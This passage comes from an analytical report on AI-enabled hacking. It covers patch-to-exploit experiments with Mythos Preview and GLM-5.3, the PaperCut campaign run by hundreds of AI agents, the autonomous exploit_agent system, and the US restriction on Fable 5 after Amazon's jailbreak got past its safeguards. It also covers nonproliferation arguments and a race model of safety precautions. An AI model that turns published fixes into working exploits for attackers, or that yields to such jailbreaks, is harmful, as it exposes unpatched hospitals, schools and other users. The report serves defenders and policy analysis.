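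The second task is turning models into tools that ordinary staff can use. A hospital can't simply let a model change its systems, because a faulty update might interrupt care. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest testing tools on *digital twins*, which are detailed simulations of real networks, before using them on live equipment. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, with simulated hospitals for testing.

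The third task is distribution. Hospitals, utilities and ports often have old equipment and few security staff. There have mostly been too few human attackers to target them all, but cheaper attacks could change that. Vendors have little reason to build products for such small and varied customers, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to fund engineers to work inside these organisations and to promise to buy tools that meet set standards.

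The open-source counts support Ee and Kraprayoon's central claim, since finding more flaws did not by itself produce many more fixes. But the proposed remedies may be too slow for the current race. They say training enough skilled people could take years, and they assume open-weight models trail by about eight months, longer than AISI's latest estimate. Working through cloud providers and other large suppliers seems the most feasible option within a few months. Embedded engineers and hospital simulators would help more with capabilities that arrive later.

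Anthropic has begun to address part of this gap. Infobae reports that OSS Scanner belongs to a larger package called Anthropic Cyber Mission, which also includes a programme for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Like the original project, the programme will help only as far as operators have the staff to act on what they learn.

### The costs of managed access

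Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so restricting it also withheld benefits unrelated to finding flaws. The model helped staff at one partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, while other banks had to wait for such help. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that this delay is a real drawback and think society should decide which capabilities justify it.

Restricting access also makes a developer's claims hard to check. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details, and he rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Outside evidence is mixed. XBOW, a security testing company, called Mythos Preview a significant step up over existing models on XBOW's own test, while Stenberg saw no such advantage for curl. The ledger will let researchers examine more findings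 as disclosure periods end, but it can't show how other models would have performed on the same code.

Protection is unequal too. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the first Glasswing group was mostly big American companies, although important parts of the world's digital infrastructure are elsewhere. The later expansion to more countries reduced that imbalance, but many of the organisations with the weakest defences would struggle to use the model even if they had it. A small hospital can still benefit when Microsoft or Cisco fixes a product it relies on, but only after someone at the hospital installs the update.

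## The patch gap: when a published fix helps attackers

Publishing a software update may make a hospital less safe until the hospital installs it, because anyone can look for the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see which lines changed. Security researchers call a flaw with a published fix an *n-day*.

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports Google's view that n-days suit AI better than zero days because they require less searching. To find a zero day, a model has to search a whole program, but for an n-day it mainly needs the versions before and after the fix and the maker's notes on what changed.

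The patch gap often begins before users can install the fix. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships the new version. It describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but anyone can read the code. Once the update ships, installing it can take a while because IT teams often test patches for crashes first, and many patches require downtime. Most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

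### Exploits within hours

Working back from a fix to an attack used to require scarce experts, which gave defenders some time. In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much of this work Claude Mythos Preview could do. The study used flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches without help.

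The model also built eight exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so the model had to work from the compiled program. It produced its first demonstration attack on Windows in 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight exploits took about 5.7 hours. Keeping source code private therefore gives less protection than it once did.

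Anthropic concluded that one person could turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars, as The Decoder reported. In June, the danger from Mythos-level models was still mostly a forecast. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, and it failed to build a full exploit from more than half of the patches. Anthropic's publicly available models built fewer exploits, and only after the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards.

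### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

By October, attackers could download a model that did similar work. Ament and colleagues, at Epoch AI, gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and left it to choose which flaws to exploit and build the attack. The goal was a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

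GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

An attack of this kind costs the same however many people visit the page, and Firefox has about 200 million users. With a new version every week, an attacker would spend roughly $52,000 a year to keep the attack working. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, and an attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of that preparation.

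Published fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. The browser's other protections held until the model also exploited a separate flaw that nobody had published, which KIberblick says the model found again in every attempt. Because all six successes relied on this flaw, they are not six independent tests. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks harder, but they don't know whether it stops them.

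The same approach failed against Google Chrome after another $100,000 or so of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than GLM-5.3 on browser exploits, became available for download a few days later. In a separate test that Kumari describes, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known Chrome flaws. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. That attack threatens only people who haven't installed the fixes, whereas Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox worked on fully updated browsers.

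No company providing access to GLM-5.3, including its developer Z.ai, blocked any of Epoch AI's requests. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. Such requests are hard to filter because defenders also compare software versions and build test exploits to learn which updates are urgent.

Ament and colleagues measured what one kind of attack costs, but not how many people would attempt it. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

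### The PaperCut break-ins

On 27 August 2026, PaperCut, whose software manages office printing, issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days after the patches came out, someone began a much larger campaign. The security company GreyNoise, which runs a worldwide network of sensors to attract and study attacks, reconstructed the timeline.

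| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads PaperCut's advisory and the versions from before and after the patch |
| 31 August, 15:54 | Comparison of the versions and work on exploits |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Main campaign begins, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
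| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, which ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software that lets models work on code. The agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut systems belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker took full control of the network at only 12 organisations, in between 5 and 144 minutes. The number is low partly because ordinary defences helped in some places, including a Cloudflare web firewall that stopped at least one attack, and partly because the attacker did not follow up on most of the break-ins.

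The evidence that AI took part is unusually direct. GreyNoise says it observed the agents at work. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files from a server the attacker had left open, including comparisons of patched and unpatched versions. Google, however, said only that the attacker probably used AI, according to OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*.

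It is harder to judge how much AI helped. The attacker also searched the internet for other people's exploits, so the patch may not have been the only source. Security researchers had used AI to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Criminals had also broken into organisations through PaperCut before, in some cases to extort money. AI most clearly helped with speed, since the attacker went from an empty workspace to a first victim in just under four hours.

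A person was still in charge of the campaign, and the software paused at least once for permission to continue. But the attacker's control was imperfect. They told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, yet 20 of the 440 compromised systems were in those countries.

### An early attempt on PHP

The programming language PHP runs on the servers of roughly 70 per cent of websites whose server language is known. On 11 August, the security firm Calif told PHP's maintainers about a way to take over such servers. OpenAI independently traced the problem to the same cause, and the security firm Wiz reported its own findings on 24 August. AI helped with several of these investigations, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. The two flaws are together known as PHP2Shell, and the maintainers kept them secret while preparing patches for release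 on 21 October.

CJ Moses of Amazon reported that on 17 October, four days before disclosure, someone tried to exploit PHP2Shell on one of Amazon's decoy servers. Amazon inferred that a malicious actor was responsible because the attempt came through a commercial anonymity service. It doesn't know how that person learned of the flaws. No public evidence connects the attempt with AI, and an attempt on a decoy doesn't show that anyone broke into a real website.

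More attempts followed on 21 October, starting about 12 hours before the scheduled release. Chainguard, a software company, then published the fix in its own products about six hours early. Cloudflare's chief executive said in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

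Those numbers overstate the damage. The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in but withdrew the report on 22 October because further analysis found only scanning and failed attacks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, the researcher Yotam Perkal suggests that attacks failed because servers place programs at random locations in memory, which makes remote attacks unreliable, and because most of the public exploits didn't work on real systems. He thought many of them were AI-written. VulnCheck did build an exploit that worked against several recent versions despite this protection.

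The PHP case is therefore weak evidence that AI turns patches into successful attacks. It is better evidence that people will try quickly, and that even failed attempts create work for defenders. Google found that hundreds of useless exploits appeared online after the patches, and security teams had to check each one.

### An attack system without an operator

Google reported a more automated operation on 16 November. Its analysts had found a system named exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch announcement, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. It used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate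 both the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop".

The analysts saw the software, stolen data and scripts for further break-ins. The stolen data shows that the operator had victims, but not how many of them exploit_agent had breached by itself. The project was labelled a "pilot" in one file, which suggests it was still a trial. Victim records suggest an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

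It is uncertain who ran the attack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, says the operator spoke Russian. The evidence in the other accounts is a configuration file with comments in Russian, and OKDiario reports that the file also had instructions in English. Google has not named a culprit. It has a commercial interest in the subject, because its announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes a Google security product.

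Other evidence suggests that exploit_agent was not an isolated case. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a free AI security-testing tool, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX directly between 3 October and 5 November, when agents sent them requests containing the agents' working notes from criminal campaigns. Google found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier.

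### More fixes, less time for each

Faster discovery of flaws leads to more fixes, as it has in the early-access programmes, and AI also shortens the time between a fix and an attack. The two effects multiply. Suppose a server's software vendors publish ten fixes for serious flaws each month, and owners install them with a deployment time constant of 30 days. If attackers need 30 days to turn a fix into an exploit, servers are exposed for an average of 11 days per fix, and at any moment the average server has 3.7 flaws that attackers can use.

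| Fixes per month | Time from fix to exploit | Deployment time constant | Usable flaws on an average server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 days | 30 days | 3.7 |
| 10 | 4 days | 30 days | 8.8 |
| 20 | 4 days | 30 days | 17.5 |
| 20 | 4 days | 8.7 days | 3.7 |

If there were twice as many fixes and an exploit existed after only four days, owners would have to install updates more than three times as fast to be no worse off than before. The numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that attackers can exploit every fix. If attackers can exploit about 40 per cent of fixes, as Mythos Preview did, all four results fall by about 60 per cent, but owners still need the same increase in speed.

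The table leaves out the benefit of fixing a flaw, which is that attackers can no longer use it on updated machines. Withholding fixes would avoid the patch gap only if nobody else found the flaws, and attackers are finding more flaws. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. A single month may be unusual, and the count doesn't show how many exploits involved AI, but it gives little reason to leave known flaws unfixed. Shortening the patch gap is a better response than withholding fixes.

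### Releasing fixes sooner, or in private

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix enters the public code at a random moment and goes out in the next release, users wait three and a half days for it on average. An attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit then has about three days to use it, compared with 13.5 days on a four-week schedule. Releasing every day would cut that to three hours. In practice, many fixes spend extra time in test versions before they reach ordinary users, so Ament and colleagues also recommend moving fixes out of testing sooner. But developers would then have less time to notice a fix that breaks something.

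Developers can instead keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it. Attackers then have to work from the released update, which users can already install. Automated scanning makes secrecy more attractive. KIberblick mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose proposed security fix attracted a scan within ten minutes of becoming public.

Private repair is awkward for open-source projects, though, because they rely on volunteers reviewing one another's changes in public, and fewer reviewers may mean more mistakes. PHP's experience also shows how hard it is to keep a secret among many organisations. The maintainers and their partners prepared the patches over 71 days, and someone was trying to exploit the flaws by day 67.

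Ament and colleagues also advise against publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Spacing the fixes out keeps attackers from learning about all the flaws at once, but it leaves at least one known flaw open for longer. A developer would need to be fairly confident that nobody else had found that flaw.

### Deadlines for installation

None of these measures protects a machine whose owner ignores the update, so governments also set deadlines. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has sometimes given federal agencies three days to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. A three-day deadline would have been just short enough to stop the large PaperCut campaign, which began four days after the patches came out. It would have been too long for two flaws that Digital Today describes. Attackers exploited one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after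 disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after less than ten hours.

A deadline that comes too late to stop the first attacks can still prevent most of the exposure. If an exploit exists after 12 hours and everyone installs the fix at the end of day three, each system is exposed for 2.5 days. With no deadline and a 30-day time constant for patching, the average exposure is 29.5 days. A federal deadline's larger weakness is that it covers only federal agencies. Of the 440 compromised PaperCut systems, 204 belonged to the education sector and nine to government or other public bodies.

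Installing updates quickly has its own risks. If each update has a one per cent chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs 20 a month without testing has an 18 per cent chance of a breakdown each month. A hospital or power company may reasonably fear that more than an attack that might never happen. Installing each update on a few machines first reduces the risk, and a three-day deadline leaves time for perhaps a day of such testing. Organisations with few technical staff will find even that difficult, especially if the number of updates keeps rising.

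Some owners switch off a vulnerable system until they can repair it. French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline during the PHP emergency. This works immediately, but only for systems the owner can manage without. A university can lose its website for a day, whereas a hospital needs constant access to its patient records.

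### Machines without updates

Publishing a fix faster does little for owners who can't get it. Ament and colleagues worry most about the software in routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many web servers run outdated versions of PHP, and moving to a supported version can mean rewriting the website that depends on the old one. For these machines, every fix published for newer versions may point attackers to a flaw that will stay unpatched.

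*Virtual patching* is a partial remedy in which a filter in front of a machine blocks attacks on a known flaw without fixing the flaw. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists it among proposals for open-source projects, along with private development and continuous releases. The Cloudflare firewall that stopped a PaperCut attack shows that filtering can work. But defenders have to write the filter about as quickly as attackers write the exploit, and a filter can't protect a device that attackers reach by another route. Owners can disconnect such devices from the internet or replace them, but this is expensive and slow for a school with old servers, and even slower for a hospital with old medical equipment.

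## The US restriction on Mythos and the case for nonproliferation

Owners who can't install fixes quickly are safer if attackers get a capability later. In June 2026 the US government tried to delay attackers by restricting access to Anthropic's newest models. The restriction, which lasted 18 days, is a rare test of *nonproliferation*, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability away from likely attackers for as long as possible.

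### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Under it, developers would be able to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) director would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

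Trump also set tasks for defenders, most of them due by 2 July. CISA had to issue instructions for protecting civilian government systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. These tasks match what Toner wants from an adaptation buffer.

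The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. But officials still have powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### From release to withdrawal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
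| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for selected American organisations; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the restriction |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including those who worked at Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according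 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Officials gave more than one reason for the restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026) said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

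Banning foreigners wasn't a very good remedy for the jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same trick. American users lost access only because Anthropic had no way to separate them from foreign users.

Anthropic also disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic said all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Cyber Security News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers had raised concerns too.

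The two sides settled the matter with a new safeguard. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and promised the government earlier access to future models. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

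### OpenAI's separate delay

The Commerce directive didn't cover OpenAI. Two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" ability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. It submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

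This delay lasted 13 days. CAISI tested the model during that time, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying companies needed no such permission. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, has called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

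### Whether access is an export

Commerce had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a specific company needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the letter's legal basis. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also relied on a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

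It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer, because the weights never leave the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export under American rules. But in 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover.

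The government's best answer is probably that a foreign developer can distill Fable 5 by training its own model on Fable 5's outputs. But the rules on exports to foreigners within the United States exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the withdrawal.

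Sending a model's weights abroad is much more clearly an export. But as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. Export law therefore gives the government the most control over models whose developers can already restrict them.

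### What happened to the 18 days

Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* reports that more than 50 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, said that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. The restriction took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find and fix bugs.

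The loss was probably smaller than these protests suggest. The partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days, and they presumably still had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Open-source maintainers already had far more unfixed reports than they could handle in 18 days, but companies that fix their own code quickly had more to lose.

It is less clear how the government used the time. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that by the week of 20 June CISA had a new directive, BOD 26-04, with a matrix for scoring how urgently agencies should fix a flaw, though CISA may have planned it well before the restriction. An official had justified the restriction as time to harden government systems, but SC Media cites a Reuters report that CISA did not start scanning them with Mythos until shortly after Commerce lifted the controls.

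The race model shows why that order matters. With a four-month lag and a six-month deployment time constant, postponing a capability's spread by 18 days reduces exposure by about nine days per machine. If defenders make no progress during those 18 days, they gain nothing. If defenders lose those 18 days and the capability still spreads on its original date, exposure rises by about ten days. The June restriction did not stop open-weight developers from working, although it may have briefly interrupted distillation, and defenders kept most of their tools. Its net effect on exposure was therefore probably small, and it could have either raised or lowered exposure.

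Fable 5's new classifier stayed in place after the restriction ended. Anthropic said the classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expected it to make the model harder to use for defensive security.

### The argument for nonproliferation

The government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that may have added little to what attackers could do. The general case for nonproliferation is stronger. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, made that case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

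The case for nonproliferation starts from the offence–defence balance. In biology, one group could release a pathogen that spreads by itself, while protecting a population takes vaccines, equipment and hospitals. In critical infrastructure, operators run old systems that they can rarely shut down to update. If attackers have a lasting advantage in these fields, giving everyone the same model makes everyone less safe, even though defenders far outnumber attackers.

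Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want to keep dangerous capabilities from *rogue actors*, such as terrorists. They propose that governments track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, much as they do with material for nuclear weapons. Developers would protect model weights from theft and use safeguards and customer checks to prevent misuse. Rival states could support such a system because a terrorist with a new pathogen threatens all of them.

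Imperfect controls are still useful because most would-be attackers have little money or skill, so each obstacle reduces their number. When one successful attack could kill millions, a delay of a few years may prevent irreversible harm. Chip controls also limit how many copies of a model an attacker can run at once. That matters for an operation like the PaperCut campaign, which used hundreds of agents, but much less for someone who needs advice on a single pathogen.

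### Toner's objection

Toner doubts that such controls can last, because the cost of reaching a given dangerous capability falls over time. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every six and a half months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues' figures imply for image labelling. It would cost about $3 million in less than three years and about $100,000 in five and a half. Costs may fall at different rates for other capabilities, but a steady fall would eventually let many more developers afford them.

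A government has to watch only a few large companies at first, then thousands of businesses and universities, and eventually ordinary people with a few computers. Each step requires more intrusive surveillance, yet more people escape it. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here, because the cost of enriching uranium hasn't fallen nearly as fast as the cost of developing a given AI capability.

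Toner still accepts short delays that give people time to prepare, and Hendrycks and his co-authors could accept most of that preparation. They disagree about what to do when the preparation is unfinished or can't be finished.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release put more weight on the number of defenders. With an open-weight model, a hospital or a foreign government can inspect its own systems without applying for approval. Open release is irreversible, which is usually an argument against it, but here it means defenders can rely on the model not being withdrawn, as Fable 5 was on a Friday evening.

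A test by the security company Semgrep gives this argument some support. Semgrep asked models to find a common flaw in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how often it is right. The best Claude model, running in Anthropic's own coding software, scored 37 per cent. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per flaw found, roughly an eighth of the frontier models' cost. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one type of flaw. The test still shows that cheap models can already do useful defensive work, but attackers can run them just as cheaply.

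Restriction also leaves other suppliers free to sell. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra system as offering frontier ability "without the risk of export controls", because it switches to other models when one becomes unavailable. Fugu Ultra still depends on other providers' models, but customers who lost Fable 5 in June had a good reason to consider it.

### How long a delay can last

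The June restriction doesn't show how long a government could hold a capability back, because it ended by agreement while American models still led on exploits. It also tested only controls on use, so it provides no evidence about controlling chips or protecting weights.

Later events support Toner's argument, at least for hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about two months after Commerce lifted the controls, and its browser exploit results were close to those of Mythos Preview. Longer restrictions on Anthropic's customers wouldn't have stopped that release, unless Z.ai depended on access to Anthropic's models. For this reason, Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University call such controls a temporary solution in their CyberScoop article *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026).

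AISI estimates that frontier hacking abilities reach open-weight models in four to seven months, which is long enough to fix many flaws if software owners are ready. Some critics understate this delay. Srinivas Mukkamala, head of the security firm Securin, told SC Media that frontier abilities become open-weight "in a few weeks". A longer delay would require the cooperation of open-weight developers in other countries, but China's draft controls largely exempt open releases.

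### Whether defence can catch up

The official who wanted a few weeks to harden government systems assumed that defence could catch up quickly. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think this may be true of important software, because companies such as Mozilla could use Mythos to find and patch flaws before attackers exploited them. Open-source repairs under Glasswing have been slow, however, which is less encouraging.

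Ji and Lohn say the harder part of the work is installing patches on fragile, understaffed systems that must run all the time. They add that the government had cut CISA's resources. Eighteen days would have been too short for most of this work, even if every official had started on 12 June. It is still unclear whether defenders of critical infrastructure could catch up in a year or two, and that question matters more to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument.

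The June episode concerned only hacking, so it does not affect their case about biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect biological threats to be much harder to defend against, because vaccines, stockpiles and systems for detecting pathogens take a long time to build. This helps the case for nonproliferation, since every extra month of delay is valuable when defences are far from ready. It also means short delays achieve little unless work on the defences began long before. Toner can accept both points and still doubt that controls would last long enough for the defences to be built.

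### Who pays for a delay

The restriction hurt people outside the United States most. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities were "stunted by the loss". American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its international partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects that government control of access keeps the best tools from defenders and global partners, though OpenAI also loses sales when it can't serve them.

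Permanent nonproliferation would make this inequality permanent and add the surveillance that Toner fears. Open release puts the burden on different people, mainly those whose machines can't receive updates, who face attackers with better tools and have little say in a developer's decision to publish. The June episode shows who lost access to two models for 18 days, but nobody knows how many attacks the restriction might have prevented, so those losses can't be compared with the harm the attacks would have done.

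Being candid may also hurt developers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a company that discovers a dangerous biological ability in its next model might hesitate to tell officials after seeing what happened to Anthropic. If it stays silent, the government loses preparation time that a later restriction could not restore. Anthropic proposes a common scale for jailbreaks, which would measure how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to find and use. If the scale were agreed in advance, a company could roughly predict what would happen after it reported a problem.

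## Safeguard commitments when developers compete

A developer that delays a model until its safeguards are ready may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Developers are therefore competing with one another while defenders try to prepare before a capability spreads. Some developers have promised to hold back any model that lacks adequate safeguards. Such a promise is easy to keep when a developer has a long lead, but much harder when a competitor is close behind.

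### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

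A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A's capability is 0.8, team B's is 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If A took every precaution, B could win by setting its safety level just below 0.7. B would then expect a payoff of nearly 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it let A win, so it would cut its precautions. To prevent this, A has to lower its safety level to 0.6. B could then win only by going below 0.3, which would bring it no more than the 0.3 it expects from letting A win. A therefore wins the race with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

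In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rose to 1, A's safety level would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would be 70 per cent. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but A led by 0.5 or more, A could take every precaution.

The next table gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities. It uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* set to 1, so the largest possible gap in capability counts as much as dropping every precaution.

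| Capabilities each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here, and so, less intuitively, does information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same level of precaution.

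If capability matters much more than risk-taking, the danger falls in every case, and adding teams can reduce it further. With *μ* at 5, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

### Safeguards added after release

The model assumes that a team sets its safety level before it wins and can't improve it later. That is roughly true of an open-weight release, but a closed developer can keep improving its safeguards after release, as Anthropic did when it added a new classifier to Fable 5. Suppose a missing safeguard creates a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each month. Releasing three months before the safeguard is ready then creates a risk of about 6 per cent, which stops growing once the safeguard is in place.

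Winning is also less decisive than in the model. The second developer to reach a hacking capability can still sell its product, which reduces the pressure to cut corners. But attackers can use that product too, so a careful winner protects people less than the model implies.

Precautions also do not always slow a developer down much. One group of staff can build classifiers while another trains the model. Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced its 2025 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at a reasonable cost to the company.

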